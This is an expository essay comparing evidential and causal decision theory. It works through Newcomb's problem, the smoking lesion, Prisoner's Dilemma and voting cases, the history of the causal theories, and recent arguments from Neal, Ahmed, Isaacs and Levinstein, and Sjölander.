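# Evidential and causal decision theory, and the difficulty of building an evidential agent

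## The two theories and the problems that separate them

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. In both, the agent averages the value of each available act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the act with the highest average. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. An agent following EDT chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, while an agent following CDT chooses the act it expects to cause the best results. For most decisions the two theories pick the same act, since an act is usually good news because of the good it does. They pick different acts when an act is a sign of something the agent cares about but cannot influence.

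Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969, chiefly over a puzzle about two boxes called Newcomb's problem, and computer scientists took up the question later. A program that runs inside the world it acts on can meet copies of itself, or people who have read its source code. Its choice then carries information about things it does not affect. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) treats EDT and CDT as the two main candidates for how such an agent should decide.

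### Probability, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent with two sets of numbers. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how confident the agent is that something is true. A utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. The units of utility are arbitrary, but a gain of 10 counts for twice as much as a gain of 5. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an agent who assigns one unit of utility to each dollar, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

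A less trivial case comes from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns passing a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she does better not to have studied, so she concludes that studying is a waste of effort.

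Not studying *dominates* studying, meaning it has the better outcome in every state of the world on her list. The argument is bad because studying changes which state she is likely to end up in. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

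Evidential and causal decision theorists agree that dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, but they disagree about the kind of independence required. EDT requires probabilistic independence, which means that learning which act is performed should not change the agent's confidence in the state. CDT requires that the act have no causal influence on the state. Each side accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

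### The two formulas

Write P(S | A) for the probability of S given A. It equals P(S and A) divided by P(A), and it measures how confident the agent would be in S on learning A. (The ratio has no value when P(A) is zero.) Let the states S be a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and let U(A and S) be the utility of doing A when S holds. EDT ranks acts by

**EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)**

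where Σ means "add up over all the states". This quantity is the act's conditional expected utility, and it is what the student's sum computed. The agent may carve up the possibilities however it likes, so long as each state, together with the act, settles everything it cares about.

CDT has several formulations. In the one due to the philosopher David Lewis, an agent ranks acts by

**EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)**

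Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full description of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its available acts. The agent cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true, so the probability it assigns to each one is not conditioned on the act and stays the same while it compares acts.

Suppose the student is 20% confident that she would pass whether or not she studied, 70% confident that she would pass only if she studied, and 10% confident that she would fail regardless. Studying gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. These are the same numbers as before, because the only link between studying and passing in this case is that studying helps.

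The two theories' numbers can differ when part of the link between an act and an outcome is evidential rather than causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on one toss is a reason to expect heads on the next, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Conditional probabilities reflect this kind of connection as well as causal ones, so EDT gives weight to both, while CDT gives weight only to causes.

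### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor cannot see the future or change the contents now, but its forecasts are correct for 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The agent knows all of this. It wants only money and values each additional dollar equally.

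| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an evidential agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the sum:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

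The evidential agent takes one box, and by a wide margin.

A causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which comes to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so the agent does not need to work out q.

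The causal formula allows only states that the act cannot influence, which in Newcomb's problem are the contents of the box. Choosing the wrong states can easily turn the causal calculation into the evidential one. Suppose the causal agent lists its states as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. It would then calculate an expected $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so it would take one. But the act influences those states, because if the million is already in the box, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

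How good does the predictor have to be for the theories to disagree? Call its accuracy R. One-boxing has a conditional expected utility of R × 1,000,000, and two-boxing has 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. One-boxing is ahead when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

or 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, which gives R > 0.5005. A predictor right 50.05% of the time marks the boundary, and anything better sends the evidential agent to one box. The threshold is this low because the million is so large beside the thousand. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the predictor would need to be right more than 55% of the time.

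That low threshold seems inconsistent with how people react to the puzzle. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and he thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to succeed. Neal thinks he was mistaken and that many people would still take one box at 60%. Either way, the conditional expected utilities at 60% are $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both, so someone who cares only about dollars and takes one box at 99% but both at 60% is following neither theory.

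The low threshold also affects whether the problem could ever arise. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, wrote in 2014 that the problem describes a science-fictional situation no real person will face. Neal disagrees, arguing that a predictor of middling accuracy needs no special powers. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, presumably including how they choose between the boxes. An organiser with plenty of money and few scruples could sort participants into categories, look up how people in each category have chosen before, and predict accordingly.

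In any realistic version of the problem, the predictor's accuracy must hold up given everything else the agent knows. Neal argues that a game-show version published by Viger, Hefer and Viger in 2019 fails this condition. In it, a philosophy student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The predictor had asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and her classmates had just scoffed at a contestant who took one box. She could therefore work out before choosing that the predictor expected someone like her to take both boxes and had left the opaque one empty. Her choice gave her no further evidence about its contents, so an evidential agent in her place would also have taken both boxes.

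### Conditioning and intervention

Everitt and colleagues use a causal diagram to state precisely how the two calculations differ. The diagram has three variables: a hidden state of the world, the agent's act, and the outcome.

```
      hidden state
       /        \
      v          v
    act  ----->  outcome
```

An arrow runs from each cause to what it affects. In Newcomb's problem the hidden state is whatever the predictor detected in the agent, along with the contents of the box that followed from it. This state helps produce the act and also helps fix the payoff. No arrow runs back from the act to the hidden state. The diagram splits the agent's overall probabilities into three factors:

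P(state, act, outcome) = P(state) × P(act | state) × P(outcome | state, act)

To *condition* on an act, the agent keeps the diagram whole, discards every possibility in which it does something else, and looks at what remains. Because the hidden state helped produce the act, the remaining possibilities are a skewed sample of hidden states. To *intervene*, the agent imagines setting the act from outside. It erases the arrow that leads into the act, drops the factor P(act | state), and leaves the hidden state at its original odds. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(act). The probability of an outcome then comes out in two ways:

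- Conditioning (EDT): P(outcome | act) = Σ P(outcome | state, act) × P(state | act)
- Intervention (CDT): P(outcome | do(act)) = Σ P(outcome | state, act) × P(state)

Only the last term differs. Under EDT the act counts as evidence about the hidden state, and under CDT it does not. Everitt and colleagues give an example. Looking at cat pictures online is a way to procrastinate, and it may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad. Someone who notices herself doing this might reasonably suspect the air, but she would have no such reason if a friend had forced the pictures on her.

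An evidential agent can calculate from its probabilities alone. A causal agent also needs a causal diagram, including the direction of each arrow, because the do-operation is undefined without one.

### The smoking lesion

Many people are drawn to the evidential answer in Newcomb's problem, but the smoking lesion is a standard case in which most are drawn to the causal one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that in the 1950s tobacco companies tried to explain away the high cancer rates among smokers by suggesting that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. Philosophers took up the suggestion and asked what a smoker should do if it were true.

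Suppose, then, that smoking is harmless. A lesion makes people likely to smoke and, separately, likely to get cancer. The agent values smoking at 10 and counts cancer as a loss of 100. Half of smokers get cancer, against 10% of everybody else. For an evidential agent the sums are:

- Smoke: 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40
- Abstain: 0 − 0.1 × 100 = −10

The evidential agent abstains, and it would also abstain if smoking did cause cancer at those rates, because the conditional probabilities would be the same. The chance of cancer is 40 percentage points higher given smoking, and with these utilities any gap above 10 points would be enough to make the agent abstain.

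A causal agent uses the same probability of cancer to evaluate smoking and abstaining, because giving up cigarettes cannot remove a lesion. In the diagram, the lesion is the hidden state, and setting the act from outside does not change its probability. Suppose the agent thinks it as likely as not that it will smoke. Its overall probability of cancer is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, so smoking is worth 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −20 and abstaining is worth −30. A different starting probability would change both values by the same amount, so smoking would still be ahead by 10 and the causal agent would still smoke.

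Everitt and colleagues find this story confusing because people know that smoking does cause cancer, so they use a parasite instead. The parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. An agent holding a kitten must decide whether to stroke it. Stroking is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but infected people tend to do it, so an evidential agent doesn't stroke the kitten.

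The smoking lesion problem has the same causal diagram as Newcomb's problem. In both, a hidden state affects the act and the payoff, and the act cannot affect the hidden state. Anyone who wants to take one box and also to smoke needs to explain why the two cases differ. The best-known attempt is the tickle defence, which says that agents who already feel the urge to smoke get no further evidence from smoking that they have the lesion.

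### Cases without a predictor or a disease

Similarity between two people can do the work of a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, police hold two partners in separate cells and each must confess or stay silent. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* the prison terms, for an agent who cares only about its own, are these:

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 5 years | 0 years |
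| Stay silent | 8 years | 1 year |

Confessing dominates because it saves three years if the partner confesses and one year if he stays silent. The prisoners are in separate cells, so neither's choice can affect the other's, and a causal agent confesses. Suppose the two think alike, and each is 80% confident that the other will choose as he does. A prisoner's expected sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if he stays silent and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if he confesses. An evidential agent therefore stays silent, and would do so at any confidence above two thirds.

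Voting in a large election can have the same structure. One ballot will almost certainly not decide the result, so a voter who cares only about the result and finds the trip a nuisance has little causal reason to go. But if she thinks that one or two per cent of her candidate's supporters will reason as she does and reach the same decision, her voting is evidence that thousands of others will vote too, so EDT probably recommends that she vote.

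These examples matter because they show that the two theories can disagree without a perfect predictor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature is an inferior act that is correlated with a good state it does nothing to promote. Everitt and colleagues think this pattern is fairly common, citing employers who judge whether staff are trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend. Such guesses are often much more accurate than chance, and when one payoff is much larger than the other, even modestly better accuracy than chance is enough for the theories to recommend different acts.

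### From Jeffrey to the causal theories

The evidential theory came first. Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, using a formula that does not refer to causes. According to the preface to the 2016 edition of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, it was the version of decision theory that most philosophers knew by the end of the 1960s.

In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle now known as Newcomb's problem. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal at a cocktail party, which Nozick later called the most consequential party he had attended. Nozick discussed the problem in his dissertation and then in his 1969 paper, where he presented it as a conflict between two principles that had both seemed beyond question: maximise expected utility, and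 never choose a dominated act. So many replies followed that the term "Newcombmania" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

Causal theories developed from attempts to resolve the conflict between expected utility and dominance. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional statement "if I were to do A, S would hold". The statement "if I were to take both boxes, the opaque box would be full" is true exactly when the box is already full, so its probability does not depend on the choice. Expected utility then agrees with dominance, and the agent takes both boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978 and drew the distinction between evidential and causal theories. They called the evidential quantity an act's *value*, meaning its value as news, and the causal quantity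 its *utility*.

Stalnaker's device can fail when chance is involved. If nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, and then the probabilities of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" need not add up to one. In 1980, Brian Skyrms avoided such statements by separating the factors an agent can influence from those it cannot, and averaging over the second group using their unconditional probabilities. Lewis's dependency hypotheses followed in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all these versions give the same advice wherever their background assumptions hold, as they do in Newcomb's problem. Lewis, and later James Joyce in a 1999 book, gave causal decision theory its fullest defence.

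### How philosophers divide

Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students. He reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, yet they split nearly in half, each side "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

Half a century later the split was still there. The latest PhilPapers survey, an online poll of professional philosophers, dates from 2020 and had 1,785 respondents. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 714 of them skipped the question on Newcomb's problem or did not know the subject well enough to answer. Of the other 1,071, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one. About 31% gave some other answer, such as being undecided. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a few people endorsed both options.)

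Specialists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks down the same data by field, lists 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. The group is small, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. Close study of the arguments may lead people to CDT, or people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to go into decision theory. We cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right.

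## The case for causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists hold that the point of choosing is to make things go better, and that a choice can do this only through its effects. An act may also be evidence of good or bad things it cannot affect, but they don't count this as a reason to perform or avoid the act. Their oldest argument is the one for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### The dominance argument

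The argument has four premises:

1. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change which.
2. If the box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000.
3. If the box is empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing.
4. If one act has the better result in every possible state, and the agent cannot influence which state obtains, the agent should choose that act.

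The agent should therefore take both boxes. The predictor's accuracy is not among the premises, and causal theorists recommend taking both boxes even when the predictor is certain to be right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their case, a one-boxer facing such a predictor is sure to get the million but would still have had more by taking both.

The first three premises only restate the problem, so the dispute is over the principle in the fourth. Evidential theorists reject that principle because they accept dominance reasoning only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts.

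Causal theorists defend the principle by imagining someone who knows the state. Neal recalls a version from Nozick in which a friend of the agent sits behind the boxes and can see into the open back of the opaque one. The friend may not speak, but the agent knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one held a million dollars or nothing, and it seems perverse to ignore advice that one can already work out.

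In 2010, John Pollock used a genetic test instead of a friend. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene that has a "one-box" and a "two-box" variant. Once an agent knows its test result, its choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box, and Pollock thinks everyone would then agree that it should take both boxes. He concludes that it should also take both without the test, and that paying $500 for the result would waste money.

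Ahmed replies that the agent faces a different problem before the test than after it. Before the test, taking one box is a sign that the million is there, but afterwards it is not. Anyone who assumes that this change cannot matter because the causal facts stay the same is already assuming CDT. The reply seems right, at least on this point. The friend and the test make the fourth premise vivid, but they give an evidential theorist no independent reason to accept it.

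Ahmed also tries to show that causal agents violate dominance themselves. In his "Newcomb insurance" problem, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is 80% accurate, betting "right" has an expected gain of $5, so a causal agent makes that bet whether it took one box or both. But whatever the prediction was, taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong".

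Neal answers that no ordinary predictor could run this game. A causal agent choosing among complete plans would keep changing its mind, because leaning towards either choice makes the other look better. Its final choice would depend on stray thoughts that could be forecast only by detailed simulation. Ahmed admits that an evidential agent faces the same complaint. He aims only to show that "you could have done better" does not count against one side alone.

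### Two ways of writing the theory

In Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, which uses counterfactual conditionals, an agent ranks acts by

**EU(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would hold) × U(A and S)**

In the exam example, "If I were to study, I would pass" is true under two of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, that the student would pass either way (20%) and that she would pass only by studying (70%), so its probability is 0.9. "If I were not to study, I would pass" is true only under the first, so its probability is 0.2. With these probabilities, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the same values for studying and not studying as Lewis's.

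In this simple case, a dependency hypothesis is a set of conditionals, one for each act. Lewis's version is more general because a dependency hypothesis can also specify chances. If an agent is unsure whether a coin has a 50% or a 70% chance of landing heads when tossed, it can average over those two possibilities without assuming that there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

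*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) traces the disagreement between EDT and CDT to the same source that the causal diagram showed. Let K stand for the factors that an act A cannot affect. EDT weights them by P(K | A) and CDT by P(K), so the theories differ only over whether an agent considering A should revise its opinion about things that A cannot change.

### The charge of managing the news

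Lewis thought revising one's opinion in this way was a kind of self-deception. In 1981 he wrote that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because agents who follow it seek good news about facts they cannot change. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes an act's *efficacy*, its power to produce good results, from its *auspiciousness*, its value as a sign of them. Joyce drew the same contrast in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), where he held that a rational agent acts to bring about good results even when doing so is a sign of bad ones.

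In Neal's voting example, a woman is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. On balance she supports the liberal candidate. She thinks that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the way she does, and that her decision is no evidence of what anyone else will do. If she votes, she should expect a higher turnout among conscientious people, most of whom support the conservative. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home, even if voting is no trouble to her. Neal finds this bizarre, and suspects that evidential reasoning about elections appeals to people only when it agrees with their sense of civic duty.

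An evidential agent will also sometimes pay to remain ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent knows that if it looks inside, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and that a reliable predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If it pays, it will take only the opaque box and probably find the million, so it pays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. But Isaacs and Levinstein do not think this example damages EDT much, because the agent spends the dollar to stop its later self from making a choice that it already regards as a mistake.

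Evidential theorists have answers to the general charge too. An agent that wants to know how well things would go if it did A should look only at possibilities in which it does A, and P(K | A) is how likely K is among those. Isaacs and Levinstein set out this defence and concede that, so described, EDT is not clearly irrational. Ahmed distinguishes choosing acts for what they indicate from tampering with one's own beliefs. An agent that only wanted to feel good about the world would take a pill that made it think everything was wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that anything is wonderful.

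Newcomb's problem is also a poor test of whether EDT manages the news, because an agent can take one box without treating the act as news. An agent following functional decision theory, a more recent rival to both theories, chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure has an influence, including on the prediction. It takes one box but leaves the probabilities of everything outside that influence unchanged. Showing that EDT manages the news therefore requires a case in which the only possible reason for the act is the news it brings.

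### Neal's realistic predictors

Neal thinks people get Newcomb's problem wrong because they have no clear picture of how the predictor works. He thinks that once they have one, taking both boxes looks plainly right.

In one example of his category-based predictor, 80% of the population belongs to a category in which 5% of people take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. A predictor who forecasts the more common choice in each category will be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. The predictor can be 77% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers by forecasting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

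The predictor has to deceive people to collect the data, since what they say about an imaginary million may not match what they would do with a real one. It tells a sample of people that it has a certain accuracy, bribes others to vouch for this, and watches what the sample chooses. If the choices would not support the claimed accuracy, it tries again with another figure until the claim and the data agree, after which it can state its accuracy truthfully.

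Like the philosophy student on the game show, a participant who knows both her category and the predictor's rule for it learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice. If she has other private knowledge, her choice can still be evidence about the prediction. Neal modelled a predictor with 70% accuracy and a participant who knows of a trait in herself that the predictor has not measured. If half the population shares the trait, she should still trust the 70% figure. If only a fifth share it, her confidence should drop to about 56%, still well above the 50.05% threshold at which EDT switches to recommending one box.

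Neal then argues from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke, to Newcomb's problem. Defenders of EDT usually explain this verdict by the tickle defence, so Neal changes the story so that the urge to smoke is no longer evidence of the lesion. In the new version, everyone has an equally strong urge to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, and the lesion works by disposing people to reason causally. Deciding to smoke is now evidence of the lesion, but Neal thinks the agent should still smoke.

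Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd because a lesion that made people smoke would also do so among those who had never heard of its link to cancer. For those people, EDT and CDT lead to the same choice, so the lesion could not make them smoke by influencing which theory they follow. This is a good objection to the story's medical plausibility, but Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everybody has heard of the link.

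His next step is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills the opaque box for every participant if most people in the population would take one box, and for nobody if most would take both. Participants know that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, say 80% or 20%, and at first they think the two equally likely. A participant who regards herself as typical can treat her own choice as a sample of one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one-boxers are the majority, given that she takes one box, is

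(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, she should be 80% confident that the opaque box is empty. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both boxes at $201,000. But everybody in her population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The common complaint that one-boxers end up richer does not apply within any one population.

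An evidential theorist can reply by comparing populations. Suppose many such games take place, with one-boxers in the majority in half of them. Then 80% of all one-boxers find the million, compared with 20% of two-boxers. Neal makes a similar observation about groups of people in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers that nobody controls which group they belong to. He is right, but the evidential theorist never denied this. The impersonal problem clarifies but does not settle whether evidence of one's group is a reason to act.

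For the standard problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and kinship, and perhaps in bowling skill. The predictor in some way uses differences of this kind to forecast choices with 80% accuracy. A participant cannot tell which differences matter, or how. Neal argues that if she knew the whole causal story, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for every causal story she might discover, he concludes that she should take both without knowing which is true. This is the same argument as the one about the friend behind the boxes, and Ahmed's reply to Pollock applies to it equally.

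The town example adds an explanation of why people might be tempted to take one box. Neal takes the explanation from a 1992 study by Shafir and Tversky, which found that some people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, although they would defect if they knew it, whichever choice it was. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking". They also told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices in a Newcomb problem, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist and only about a dollar was at stake, so the result is weak evidence about how people would choose if a million dollars were really at stake. A psychological explanation of one-boxing also cannot show that it is a mistake.

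### When the predictor simulates the chooser

A predictor who is right 99.99% of the time could not rely on sorting people into categories, because some people's choices will depend on which memory happens to surface, or on whether a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal argues that the predictor would have to scan each person's brain and run a detailed simulation of her thoughts in the deliberation room. He also assumes functionalism, the view that anything with the right pattern of mental processing has a mind. If functionalism is true, the simulation is conscious, and a person deliberating about the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation.

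This changes the causal calculation. If she is the original, taking one box instead of two loses her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box, and the original collects it. With even odds of being either, and a wish for the original to do well, the causal advantage of one box is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box against a nearly perfect predictor, as EDT does. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer both in this case and against a predictor of modest accuracy, where it recommends taking two boxes. If he is right, the case in which one-boxing is most attractive gives no reason to prefer EDT to CDT.

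Some of the assumptions can be much weaker. Taking one box is better whenever the chance of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001, so the odds need not be even. At even odds, it is enough if the simulation cares about the original's money more than a thousandth as much as it would care about its own.

But it must care a little, and the standard problem is about an agent that wants money for itself. A simulation that expects to vanish after choosing has nothing to gain, so a purely selfish agent will decide as if it were the original, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so caring about one's own future is already caring about someone who merely resembles one's present self. This view of personal identity is disputed, as is functionalism. Neal accepts that someone who rejects functionalism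 can infer from her own experience that she is the original, in which case she should take both boxes.

The weakest step is the claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation. A predictor could be right about 99% of people by cruder means if very few of them waver. If the chooser is a computer program, which Neal sets aside as a separate problem, someone may be able to prove what it will output without running it. In cases like these, there is no simulation that the chooser might be, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes against an excellent predictor, the verdict one-boxers find hardest to accept.

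Where the simulation argument works, it does so by changing the problem. An agent that might be the simulation does not know that the prediction has already been made, so the first premise of the dominance argument fails. Neal allows that some readers may refuse to call this Newcomb's problem, and says that for those readers a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

### Paying for better news

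Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case meant to show that EDT goes wrong even without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light, which is red with 90% probability after tails and 10% probability after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. After each round, they erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

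Paying does not affect how the coin landed. But if John does not pay, the red light should make him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he knows that the second light is red however the coin landed, so the light in front of him is weaker evidence of tails.

In a group of 200 prisoners where the coin lands tails for 100, if nobody pays, the tails prisoners see 180 red lights in total and the heads prisoners see 20, so people who face torture see 90% of the red lights. If everybody pays, each group sees nine more, and the share falls to 189 out of 218, or 86.7%. The captors torture 100 people either way. Paying only adds false alarms, which make a red light weaker evidence of torture. Yet an evidential agent pays, because it can spend at most $2, and a fall of about three percentage points is worth that to anyone who would give more than about $60 to escape torture.

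Isaacs and Levinstein think the case stronger than Newcomb's problem for several reasons:

- Philosophers still disagree about the right answer in Newcomb's problem, whereas paying here seems obviously foolish.
- Functional decision theory, which takes one box, joins CDT in refusing to pay, so the mistake belongs to EDT in particular.
- Evidential agents cannot point to better results, since payers suffer torture just as often as those who refuse.
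- Nothing John does later depends on the payment, so he is not protecting himself from a future mistake.
- The tickle defence does not help, because what matters is whether John actually pays, and no earlier urge could tell him that.

EDT can avoid this result on one view of how people should reason when they do not know what time it is. On that view, seeing red *now* tells John only that he sees red at least once in the two rounds. The chance of tails given at least one red light is about 84% whether he pays or not, so an evidential agent who reasons this way keeps his dollar. In the paper's draft, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) rule this out by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the reverse. John can then never have the same experience twice, and all the main views about such reasoning put the chance of tails at about 86.7% if he pays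 and 90% if he does not. Anyone who objects to the memory loss can replace the two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike.

A better reply for the evidential theorist is to require that an act be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best when one supposes one has decided to do it. Once John supposes that he has decided to pay, he already has the good news, and handing over the dollar adds nothing to it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this requirement would probably change the verdict, but they reject it because some problems have no ratifiable act and because they are criticising the classic form of EDT. An evidential agent could also avoid the trap by settling its policy before the first light, when the chance of torture is 50% under either policy and paying only loses money. The example is therefore strong evidence against the simple rule of maximising conditional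 expected utility after each observation, but a modified evidential theory may avoid the problem.

### Judging the theories by a common standard

Each theory does best by its own measure of expected utility, so an argument between them needs some other standard. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes one, using a tool from statistics called a structural equation model. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes and an "error term", which stands for everything else that affects it. For the smoking lesion the equations are:

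```
lesion  := f1(e1)
smoking := f2(lesion, e2)
cancer  := f3(lesion, smoking, e3)
utility := f4(smoking, cancer, e4)
```

The sign := means that the right-hand side causes the left. To intervene on smoking, one deletes its equation and substitutes a fixed value for smoking wherever it appears in the others. In this framework, an agent is one complete setting of the error terms e1 to e4. Those four values determine whether the agent has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer, and what would happen to her if someone made her smoke or stopped her from smoking. A population is a probability distribution over such settings.

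Sjölander defines both standard theories in terms of what the agent believes about averages over the population. An evidential agent picks the act whose performers have the highest average utility. A causal agent picks the act that would give the highest average utility if everybody were made to perform it. Sjölander then adds a third theory, *personal decision theory*, in which an agent picks the act it believes would give itself the most utility. Suppose that 60% of people would do well only if they smoked, and 40% only if they did not. Causal agents, as Sjölander defines them, would all smoke, and 60% would do well. Personal agents would each do what suited them, and all would do well.

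The common standard is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker imposed a given theory on the whole population, perhaps through education. Sjölander proves that, by this standard, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. The proofs assume that agents have correct beliefs about the quantity their theory requires them to maximise, and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

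The argument depends largely on these assumptions. A personal agent with correct beliefs knows exactly what would happen to it under each act, so it could not choose better. The definition of CDT is also unusually narrow. Lewis's agent uses its own probabilities about its own situation, not an average over a population, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have always understood CDT in the personal way. Personal decision theory may therefore be better described as CDT for a perfectly informed agent than as a rival to CDT. An evidential theorist can also object to the standard, because asking what would happen if someone *imposed* a theory is already a causal question.

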